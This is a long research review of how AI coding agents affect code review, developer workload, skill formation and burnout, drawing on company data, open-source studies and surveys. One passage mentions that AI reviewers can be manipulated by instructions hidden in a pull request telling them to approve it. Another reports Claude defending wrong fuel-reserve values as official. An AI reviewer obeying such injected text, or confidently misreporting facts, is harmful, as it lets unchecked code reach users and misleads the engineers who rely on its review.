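The company's monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. Output per developer grew to 2.09 times its earlier level, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half (3.1 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 1.5). The number of reviewers also grew by half. The ratio of reviewers to developers therefore stayed about the same, and the load per reviewer doubled because each developer produced twice as much.

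If the ratio of reviewers to developers stays fixed, doubling the pull requests per developer doubles the pull requests per reviewer, and hiring more developers who also review doesn't help. A company that raises its target for individual output therefore also requires more reviewing, without saying so, unless it reviews less of what it produces. At this company, the official measure gave engineers no credit for reviewing, so reviewing a colleague's pull request took time away from work that counted toward the target.

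The company did start to review a smaller share of its code by hand. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total more than tripled, the number of pull requests in each of these groups still rose. The table gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025 and for the corresponding 310 by April 2026. Pull requests with an AI review also appear in one of the other rows.

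| Kind of review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| AI review | 19 | 260 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but there were 50% more reviewers, so each commented on roughly as many as before. The researchers' own count also shows the median reviewer commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout the period. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer. The company had three times as much code to review, so human comments were spread more thinly.

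The records don't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without commenting read every line and found nothing wrong, saw that an AI tool had already raised the obvious points, or barely looked.

AI only partly replaced human reviewers. Since 68% of pull requests had a human reviewer and 84% had an AI one, at least 52% had both. AI most clearly replaced people among the 32% that no colleague reviewed. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically. Every pull request the company merges goes straight into the live product, so the author was the only person who had a chance to check those automatically approved changes before customers used them.

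The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those with the AI label were just as likely as others to get a human review. So people had not simply decided to review AI-generated code less.

Other companies also turned to AI reviewers. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers from The Pragmatic Engineer, dates a boom in AI review tools to February 2026, soon after engineering directors began to say that review had replaced coding as the slowest part of building software. But the survey by Newman and colleagues at a different company suggests that the tools alone do not make review more manageable, since developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. AI reviewers may save people time only when people also stop reviewing some of the work themselves, as they did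 at the company with the target.

### Faster on average, but not where people commented

Pull requests with the AI label took longer to get through review than others of the same size by the same author. After the order, they waited about 15% longer for a colleague to start reviewing, and took about 20% longer to merge after that first review. They received 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra fixing. The label wasn't randomly assigned, so engineers may have used AI for tasks that were harder to review in ways that size doesn't capture.

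Managers would see a different trend in the company's overall figures. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge, within which nine in ten pull requests finished, rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. But among pull requests with a reviewer's written comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more changes were merged without such comments, not because reviewers had become faster. Woodruff feared that firms would shorten review times in this way.

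### What reverts and later fixes can detect

The company's revert rate (the share of changes that somebody later undoes) did not rise and may have fallen slightly. It probably would have risen if the thinner review had let through much worse code. Pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be undone than comparable ones without it. The share of pull requests that engineers eventually merged also stayed about the same, but that is weak evidence of quality because approval was becoming easier to get.

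A mistake leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. The researchers therefore also checked whether each merged pull request was followed within seven days by a bug fix from the same author in the same repository. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests, and 5.3 percentage points more often after those with the AI label.

That is not necessarily evidence of worse code, because busy developers open more pull requests of every kind. To allow for this, the researchers checked how often the same author followed up with a new feature, which faulty code should not make more likely. New features were 4.8 points more common after pull requests with the AI label. The difference between the two increases, about 0.3 points, could easily be due to chance.

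The researchers call this result suggestive, because they did not know which files each pull request changed. Their measure counts unrelated fixes and misses fixes made by colleagues. They also had no data on outages, how hard the code will be to change in a year, or how well the engineers understand it. The data end ten months after the order, and such problems might take longer to appear. The evidence does make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

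### Who produced more, including managers

The researchers estimated the gain from adopting AI separately for each seniority level. They used the simplest of their methods, so the estimates are probably all too high, but readers can still compare the groups.

| Group | Developers | Rise in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers below senior level | 163 | +27% |
| Senior engineers | 110 | +42% |
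| Staff engineers (above senior) | 55 | +39% |
| Principal engineers (the highest level) | 16 | +38% |
| Managers | 42 | +86% |

The differences between the four levels of engineer are small enough to be due to chance. Managers gained much more, but they had written little code before. The researchers suggest that managers who stop programming find it hard to return because they forget the details and have to fit the work around meetings, and that AI removes much of this difficulty. They expect the line between leading engineers and doing engineering work to blur.

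The managers had already moved from writing code to directing other people's work, and AI led some of them to write code again. This runs counter to the claim that AI will turn people who write code into people who check it. Reviewers also had the managers' pull requests to check.

The gains depended more on the age of the code than on the developer's seniority. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories that the company started in 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Hao He and colleagues could not tell which AI models were responsible for the gains, because Anthropic released three during the period, each while use of the tools was already climbing steeply across the company.

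### Why review slowed at 655 firms but thinned at this one

Chen and Stratton's 655 firms took longer to approve pull requests after adopting agents, and their reviewers left more comments on each. At the company with the target, reviews in which people commented also became slower and never fully recovered. The main difference is how many pull requests people commented on.

The size of the increase probably explains much of this. Pull requests rose by about a third at the typical Jellyfish firm after it adopted agents, and reviewers could handle that by working through a longer queue. At the same pace, an engineer who reviews code for five hours a week would need less than seven hours to review a third more code, but ten to review twice as much. She might find two more hours by writing less code herself, but finding five would be much harder while her employer was also asking her to double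 her own output.

The company also used AI reviewers differently. Most of the Jellyfish firms had bought such tools, but people there still did most of the reviewing, so the tools added a check but didn't remove the queue for human review. At the company with the target, AI reviewed more pull requests than people did, and eventually it could approve some of them. Delays there grew through 2025, when people still reviewed most of the code, and eased in 2026 as more changes skipped human review. This suggests that slow review and thin review may be successive stages, and some of the 655 firms may go through both.

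Differences in how the researchers counted comments may also explain some of the gap. Bots wrote about half of all comments at the company with the target, and Hao He and colleagues excluded them. Bots could account for some or all of Chen and Stratton's 38.6% rise in comments per change if their count includes bot comments. If bots wrote none of the comments before adoption and 28% after it, human comments per change would not have risen at all (0.386 ÷ 1.386 ≈ 0.28), even though people would still have written most of the comments.

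The target itself may have encouraged quick approvals, since each developer's total depended on colleagues approving their pull requests, but evidence from one company can't show whether it did. Reviews have also become less thorough in places with no such order. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents. Awan attributes the trend to wider changes in software development.

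Similarly, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, finds that human comments per thousand lines fell both for pull requests with signs of AI use and for those without. About 80% of those without such signs still had a human reviewer, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Fewer comments per line therefore seem to be common, while a 21-point fall in the share of all pull requests reviewed by anyone seems more specific to a company that tripled its volume in a year.

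## How carefully people review machine-written code

Company records rarely show whether a reviewer read a change properly before approving it. Open-source projects publish the code, the reviewers' comments and the final decision. Since 2025, autonomous agents have sent these projects many pull requests, and researchers have used the public record to compare how people respond to those from agents and those from other people.

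### What happens to agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars. The sample came from AIDev, a public collection of more than 932,000 pull requests that records which ones agents wrote. Of the pull requests examined, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI tools, and 15.9% had a person take part in the review.

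These figures look less alarming when compared with those for human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues could compare the two in a smaller set of projects that received both. The percentages in the table come from the paper's counts and cover all the pull requests in each group.

| Recorded review | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
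| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The overall figure is much lower because of the remaining projects, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 10% had any review by a person. The lack of review there may have little to do with who wrote the code.

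Developers probably did some of the missing reviews without leaving a record. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that pull requests from Claude Code and Codex, and most of those from Cursor, appear under the developer's own account. A developer who has already read her agent's code has little reason to comment on it before merging. Duma and colleagues also had to count silent approvals as no review, so the 61.4% probably overstates the share of agents' pull requests that nobody read. The 15.9% may include developers talking to agents they had launched themselves, which isn't independent review.

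The comments differed more clearly in content. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments with text-matching rules, which matched their own reading in 96.5% of 800 cases. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 25.9% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on the human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and other commands to automated systems, people made about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones.

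Even the remaining comments include "thanks" and bare approvals. The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents may have submitted work that needed less discussion. An instruction to an agent can also follow a careful reading, since people usually find a fault before telling an agent to fix it.

### Stricter with agents in some projects

Other evidence suggests that reviewers can be harder on agents than on colleagues. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by an agent called Devin, with 953 human ones in the same five repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on 89% of the agent pull requests and 95% of the human ones. But people other than the author approved only 35% of the agent pull requests, compared with 53% of the human ones, and the projects merged 41% and 80% respectively.

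Much of the gap in merge rates between human and agent pull requests comes from permissions. Among pull requests that no one else had approved, 61% of those by humans were still merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of those by agents. Approved changes had about a 95% chance of being merged, whoever wrote them. Still, the lower approval rate suggests that reviewers were not approving Devin's work without scrutiny. In crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents, the same deletion of code was merged under a human author but stalled at approval under a bot's account.

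*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and finds that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care, worse code, or an agent's tendency to answer every comment.

Practitioners describe both leniency and suspicion. In the online discussions that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examines, one practitioner thought that reviewers check whether code "looks professional" and then approve it faster. Others treat any AI-written code as suspect. Another complained that reviewers have to reconstruct what the code was meant to do because there is no colleague whose intention they can ask about.

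Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes "approval fatigue" on a team at Google. Developers began to click "Approve" by reflex because they faced a constant stream of small decisions, such as whether to let an agent improve a single line. These approvals mostly come while the agent is working, so the habit can form before code review begins. The team now attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, listing the changes, what they might break and how risky they are. The guide helps reviewers with very large changes, but it also lets an AI influence where they look first.

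### Duplicated code and polite comments

A program is harder to maintain when two functions do the same job, because a developer who fixes a bug in one may not know about the other. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents rewrite functionality a project already has, and how reviewers react to agents' work in general.

They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists even if the wording differs. Their score for a pull request P is

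R(P) = max cos(v(f), v(g))

where f is any function that the pull request adds, g is any function already in the project, v(f) and v(g) are their lists of numbers, and cos measures how closely two lists match. The score therefore describes the worst case, the new function that most resembles an old one. The researchers first removed functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

Across 617 pull requests in crewAI, the average duplication score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The difference means that agents' new functions tended to have closer matches in the existing code, not that 29% of their code was duplicated. Part of the gap may also reflect agents adding functions more often, if pull requests that add no functions count as zero. Huang and colleagues studied duplication only in crewAI because the calculation took a lot of computing.

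To study reviewers' reactions, Huang and colleagues used a model that sorts English text by emotion to classify comments on 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests contained more neutral language, joy and sadness, while those on people's contained more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that reviewers are less careful with agents' code because it looks plausible, so duplication builds up unnoticed.

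The paper is fairly good evidence that agents duplicated more code in one project, but weak evidence that reviewers let them. A polite reviewer can still be thorough, and few people get angry with a bot. The researchers also didn't check whether reviewers had spotted the duplicated functions and asked for changes.

### Whether reviewing skill survives without writing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a problem with automated industrial plants that may apply to code review. Once a machine runs the process, the operator's job is to monitor it and either take over or call a more experienced colleague when it goes wrong. Taking over requires practice at controlling the process. An experienced operator could bring it to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice would make it swing above and below the target. Working out what went wrong also requires an understanding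 of the process. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and the operator no longer runs the plant.

Bainbridge wrote that automation can "make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult" by removing the easy parts (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

A developer who reviews an agent's code is in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator. The agent does the routine programming that once kept her in practice, and she has to find the subtle mistakes. But a reviewer can usually spend an hour on a decision, run the program and ask the agent questions, which an operator in an emergency can't. Because she still reads code every day, Bainbridge's argument suggests that she will lose skill at writing and debugging sooner than at reading. It doesn't establish how well people can read code if they no longer write any.

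Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a related question, whether people who use AI learn less about the code they produce. They had 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps programs do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

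The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, as does Anthropic, where Tamkin works, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was only slightly faster, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and working out the fixes themselves probably taught them more.

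How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted participants in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
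| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The two people who had the assistant write code and then asked questions about it were doing something close to reviewing, and they scored highest. This fits the idea that developers can learn from code they didn't write, but two people are far too few to support it. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more.

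The experiment provides little evidence about long-term skill loss. It lasted about an hour, covered one library, Trio, and tested people immediately afterwards. Participants received a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio the next day, whereas an employee who used it every week might catch up. Shen and Tamkin measured how much new knowledge people gained, not whether experienced developers lose what they already know, and nobody had to find faults in a colleague's pull request. The researchers expect tools that do more of the work to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, but they haven't tested this.

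Better evidence will be hard to get. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains, experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover many people but don't show what they learn. The concern remains a reasonable hypothesis, but the generation of developers it describes hasn't yet worked with agents long enough to test it.

### The case for ending human review

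In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of most code. Review is meant to find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and he thinks agents can do all of this at least as well as people. A person usually reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function involved. It can then write and test a fix, at any hour.

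He also considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it. Carefully reviewing so much plausible code takes more effort than people can spare, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The company gets a longer review queue and only the appearance of safety. He says developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that as agents improve, there are fewer defects that only a person would catch. For routine changes, he believes mandatory human review is already not worth the time it takes.

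Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Agents would approve ordinary features, bug fixes and updates. Developers would mostly specify what they want and direct agents, so reviewing code would be at most a temporary role.

His argument about volume fits what happened at the company that doubled its output, where reviewers couldn't comment on all the extra code. His claim that people rubber-stamp agents' work has less support. The paper he cites is from 2015, long before coding agents, and the reviewers in *Merged, Not Measured* approved agents' pull requests less often than people's.

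Monperrus presents no new data on whether agents are better reviewers. He points out that they solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects. But those tasks begin with a description of the problem, while a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has described. In a longer draft of the paper, he lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as an open research question, and says that without one, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". That is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the crossover has already happened.

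### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on known bugs. In a "lights-off" factory, AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found later. Each AI reviewer received the pull request and a copy of the project, without being told that there was a bug, and listed its findings in order of severity.

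The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues put people's own detection rate at 50%, but this follows from how they built the test, since half of the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught. Their estimate that people and the agent together would find 82.1% is also partly arithmetic. It adds the 50% that people had caught to the agent's 64.2% success rate on the other half:

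0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

Reviewers might miss problems they would otherwise have caught if an AI has already commented on the code. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

In the half of the test made up of bugs that human reviewers had missed, Opus 5 found 64.2%, but it missed 20.4% of the bugs in the other half, which people had caught. Human reviewers and the agent each find many bugs that the other misses, which supports keeping both. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet, and it doesn't measure how many of the agent's roughly six findings per review were false alarms.

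The agents did worse on company code, with performance falling by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two very large private repositories. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, so finding them more often required knowledge of the wider system. The agents also struggled with large changes. They were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, but people were much better at finding code that would be hard to maintain. Needless duplication, which Huang and colleagues found more of in agents' code, makes code harder to maintain.

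Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested older models in *CR-Bench-v2* and got much lower scores. The best systems found about a third of 174 SWE-bench bugs that had been discovered after merging. Most of the gap seems to come from the models, because in both tests GPT-5 mini found about a third of the bugs that had escaped human review. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer. AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs, so a team that judged the tool by how sensible its comments sounded would badly overestimate it.

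### Mistakes that author and reviewer have in common

A second reviewer helps most when they miss different bugs from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bugs will together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same bugs. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that an AI reviewer often misses nearly the same bugs as another model, because models trained on similar data share blind spots. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer also has little to check the code against except the code itself.

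Zietsman, an independent researcher, tested Claude on short functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a miscounted last page, in every run. It did worse on bugs that broke an industry's conventions. All five times, it missed that an interest rate calculation used the wrong method for the bond market.

In the last experiment, four AI tools each had five attempts at finding each of five specialist bugs. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule every time. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap and defended the wrong values as the official ones. OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Q also missed it, while Google's Gemini caught it in all five attempts.

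These experiments are small, and Zietsman planted bugs chosen to test the theory. They show that AI reviewers can share blind spots, but not how often a reviewing model misses mistakes that an authoring model makes on its own. A human reviewer who didn't know the medical rule would have missed that bug too, but a company can choose a human reviewer who knows the field.

Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots. He proposes requiring several independent agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a change goes in. In Zietsman's last experiment, this would have caught the fuel error, thanks to Gemini, but not the medical one. Zietsman prefers that people first write the required behaviour as examples that a computer can check. This moves human effort from reading code to specifying it, much as Monperrus expects, but catches only the mistakes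 that somebody thought to write an example for.

Unlike human reviewers, agents are also vulnerable to instructions hidden in a pull request, for instance in a comment, that tell them to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

### Who knows the code, and who answers for it

Finding bugs is only one reason for review, and perhaps not the main one. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that found review most valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This weakens his case, because as agents get better at finding bugs, they take over the less valuable part of review. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand it, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

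Some replies to Monperrus concede that machines read code more thoroughly than people do. *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review* accepts that agents have taken over the line-by-line search for defects. *Code review in the age of agents* agrees, but argues that "Someone on the team needs a mental model of the code", since people will sometimes have to fix bugs that the agents can't.

Monperrus answers that an agent can explain any change on demand, in more detail than a busy colleague would. He admits that teams would lose informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanations on demand are enough. Everyone in the AI group could have asked for explanations, but the people who had the assistant do the work learned little. Having to approve a change does give a reviewer a reason to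 ask for an explanation.

The other objection is that a machine can't take responsibility. In *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher agrees that machines should review machine-written code, but argues that if only people can be accountable, they still need to understand what they release. Many open-source projects seem to take a similar view. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes project policies that generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it and require people to stay involved and accountable.

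Monperrus replies that companies already let automated tests and security scanners block a release without naming a person responsible for each decision. The comparison is imperfect because those tools mostly stop changes that a person might have accepted, while an approving agent would replace that person. But it does show that a company can answer for its software even if no single employee has read all of it. Ronacher compares this to the textile industry, where responsibility for a bad piece of cloth passed from the weaver to the factory. He thinks responsibility for software might shift to companies in the same way, but he doesn't yet see how. Until companies find a way, he expects the accountable developer to remain the bottleneck.

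## Workload, productivity and burnout in developers' own accounts

Repositories and company records show what developers produce and review, but not whether the work tires or satisfies them, so researchers have to ask. Most respondents say they like AI tools and save time with them. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), for example, 71% of respondents were satisfied with their tools and 11% were dissatisfied. Many respondents to such surveys also describe extra checking, pressure to produce more, and exhaustion. The surveys describe these complaints well, but they are weak evidence that AI causes them.

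### More output, but no less reviewing for most

Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Fast and Spurious*, asked 415 software practitioners how AI had affected their work. They built the questionnaire around SPACE, a framework that Nicole Forsgren and colleagues proposed in 2021 because they thought no single number could capture a developer's productivity. SPACE stands for its five dimensions:

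- Satisfaction and well-being: how fulfilled, motivated and supported developers feel.
- Performance: the quality and impact of the results, such as whether the software is reliable.
- Activity: the volume of work, such as commits and code reviews.
- Communication and collaboration: how people share information and work together.
- Efficiency and flow: how smoothly work proceeds, with few interruptions.

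A gain on one dimension can come with a loss on another, as when one developer's extra commits add to her colleagues' reviewing.

Afroz and colleagues compared people who used AI "often" or "always" with those who used it less often or never. Both groups had neutral median scores on all five dimensions, but answers to individual questions differed more.

| Answer | Frequent users | Everyone else |
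|---|---|---|
| My workload is manageable | 68.6% | 55.3% |
| I feel exhausted from work | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| I am losing interest in work | 46% | 59.6% |
| I make more commits | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| I write more test cases | 56.5% | 24.8% |
| I close more work items | 55.9% | 9.1% |
| I contribute to more code reviews | 25.1% | 9.8% |

Activity clearly rose among frequent users. Performance improved on only one of three questions. On that question, 72.7% of frequent users said they changed more lines of code per day, which is really a measure of volume. Most of them saw no improvement in the share of their tests that passed or in how quickly they learned new programming interfaces. Communication hardly changed, with more than 90% of both groups attending as many meetings as before.

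Among frequent users, 84.3% said AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. That includes those whose reviewing time stayed the same, so it doesn't show that most spend more time reviewing. Only a quarter contributed to more reviews. Similarly, Afroz and colleagues conclude that frequent users spend less time writing code, but the figure they give is for those who reported no increase (75.4%).

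Some of the other percentages probably have the same problem. According to the paper, 82.2% of infrequent users spend more time on each work item, compared with 35.8% of frequent users. AI is unlikely to have slowed down four in five of the people who seldom use it, so the 82.2% probably includes those who saw no change. If Afroz and colleagues counted the answers about exhaustion the same way, the 65.2% and 62.8% include people who gave a neutral answer.

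The written comments explain the review burden better than the percentages. Some respondents described checking their own AI's output. One spent less time generating code and more time evaluating its behaviour and design, and another thought the extra checking still took far less time than writing everything by hand. Others complained about reading code that colleagues had generated. One did not want to use AI to write code "only to become a professional code reviewer", but was reviewing more anyway because a couple of teammates had adopted the tools and didn't check the output carefully. A comparison between frequent and infrequent users does not capture this burden, because it falls on both groups.

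### Job demands, job resources and burnout

In *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2026) analysed answers from 442 developers to look for a link between AI adoption and burnout, a chronic state of exhaustion, detachment from work and reduced effectiveness. The two papers almost certainly draw on the same survey, since both start from 688 responses gathered through 56 open-source communities and they share several quotations. The survey took place no later than October 2025.

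Feng and colleagues used the Job Demands-Resources model, which psychologists developed around 2001 to explain burnout in any occupation. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload. Resources are the parts that help a person meet those demands or grow, such as freedom to decide how to work. In the model, strain arises when demands exceed resources. When a manager doubles a developer's target, for instance, the model predicts less strain if the developer can choose her own tools and has time to learn them.

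In the survey, demands combined workload with organisational pressure to use AI. Resources combined autonomy with the time and training an employer provides for learning AI. Feng and colleagues also asked whether people felt positive about using AI. Their estimates amount to the equation

burnout = 0.398 × demands − 0.360 × resources − 0.246 × positive view of AI + ε

where every quantity is in standard deviations from the average and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. A developer whose demands are one standard deviation above average, but who is otherwise typical, has a predicted burnout score about 0.4 standard deviations above average. If her resources are also one standard deviation above average, the prediction falls almost to the average (0.398 − 0.360 ≈ 0.04). All three estimates are statistically significant, and together the three factors account for about 40% of the differences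 in burnout between respondents.

Feng and colleagues conclude that AI adoption heightens burnout by increasing job demands. But they estimated only the path from demands to burnout, not one from AI adoption to demands or resources. Their model also has no measure of how much respondents use AI, although they asked about it in the survey.

AI enters the model mainly through the wording of some questions. Those about organisational pressure included whether performance evaluations depended on using AI tools effectively, but those about workload were general, such as whether people often had to do more work than they could do well. Workload contributed more to the demands score than pressure did, and general autonomy contributed more to the resources score than AI training did. Much of the result is therefore the finding, well known before generative AI, that overworked people with little say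 in their work report more burnout.

Some of the link between demands and burnout may also come from overlap between the questions used to measure them. One of the four burnout questions was whether the respondent's workload was manageable, which is very close to asking whether she has more work than she can do well.

The other paper, unlike this one, compares frequent AI users with other people. It asks the same four questions about satisfaction and well-being that Feng and colleagues used to measure burnout. Frequent AI users were about as likely as others to report exhaustion, more likely to call their workload manageable and less likely to be losing interest in work. This is evidence against a large effect of AI use on burnout, though people who were already coping well may have been more inclined to adopt the tools.

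The comments better support pressure from managers. One developer wrote, "the tools are fine, what they've done to leadership expectations is absolutely awful". Another said they were "forced to use AI so a metric can be reported". Organisational pressure was higher in larger organisations and among people whose main job was coding. Larger organisations also offered more training but less autonomy. Burnout did not differ detectably by role, organisation size or experience.

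### Hours saved and effort added

Dasanayake et al. surveyed 44 practitioners in nine organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. Thirty-eight said AI had improved their development process, and 24 estimated that it saved them at least four hours a week. On average, respondents rated its effect on productivity at 6.1 out of 7 and its effect on software quality at 5.2.

The respondents said that their effort had moved from writing code to explaining the system to the tool, writing and rewriting prompts, checking and correcting the output, and fitting it into the existing program. Fifteen found prompting difficult and time-consuming, and 16 said that too many iterations led to more reviewing. One described a cycle of reviewing, prompting again and evaluating that could take more effort than working without AI.

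In *The Illusion of Relief* by Dasanayake et al., more participants reported saving half a day a week than complained about prompting or repeated review. The paper gives no estimate of the hours spent on checking, and Dasanayake et al. say they can't tell whether total mental workload rose or fell, so the word "illusion" in the title is stronger than their findings support. Only 19 of the 44 participants were developers. The others included testers, architects and managers, some of whom may have written little code before AI.

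The respondents expected to spend more of their time defining requirements, making architectural decisions, guiding and coordinating AI agents, and validating what the agents produce. Most thought developers should remain accountable for AI-generated code.

### Four days at SAP

General impressions of AI may not match how people rate particular tasks. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) followed 22 developers at SAP for four days in the second quarter of 2025. The developers completed assigned exercises at the start and end while the researchers recorded their screens. In between, they did their normal work and logged each task on paper, noting its start and end times, whether they had used AI, how mentally demanding the task was (from 1 to 7) and how productive they had felt (from 1 to 6).

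At the start, 16 of the 22 developers were satisfied with AI tools and none were dissatisfied. They tended to agree that AI reduced their mental effort. But when they rated their own tasks, they gave development work an average load of 4.72 with AI and 4.14 without it. They found AI helpful in 88% of the development tasks where they used it, but felt only slightly more productive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

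The gap in mental load grew when Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Productivity*, looked at all kinds of work together, including meetings and email. After accounting for the type and length of each task, they found that tasks with AI scored about one point higher. In their model, a task would have to be more than two hours longer to add as much load.

One possible explanation is that developers turn to AI for harder tasks. The researchers think this unlikely because the participants said they used it mostly for monotonous work. That argument is not very strong, because they used AI in more than half of their development tasks, which can't all have been monotonous. The researchers had also encouraged them to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, so some may have used it for tasks where they normally wouldn't.

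The researchers prefer the explanation that prompting the tool and checking its output take mental effort. Their account of why ratings given right after a task don't match general opinions is also plausible. Someone looking back over months of use may mostly remember the times the tool helped most, while a rating right after a task also reflects the tedious checking.

In the set exercises, by contrast, developers finished faster and reported less workload when they used only Copilot's suggestions or only its chat than when they used neither. Those who used both in the same exercise did no better than those who used neither. The researchers suggest that choosing and switching between the two takes effort. Developers may also have tried the second method because the first was failing, in which case the difficulty of the exercise would explain both the switching and the workload. AI may have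 seemed less tiring in the exercises because they were short and self-contained, while everyday tasks involved a large existing program.

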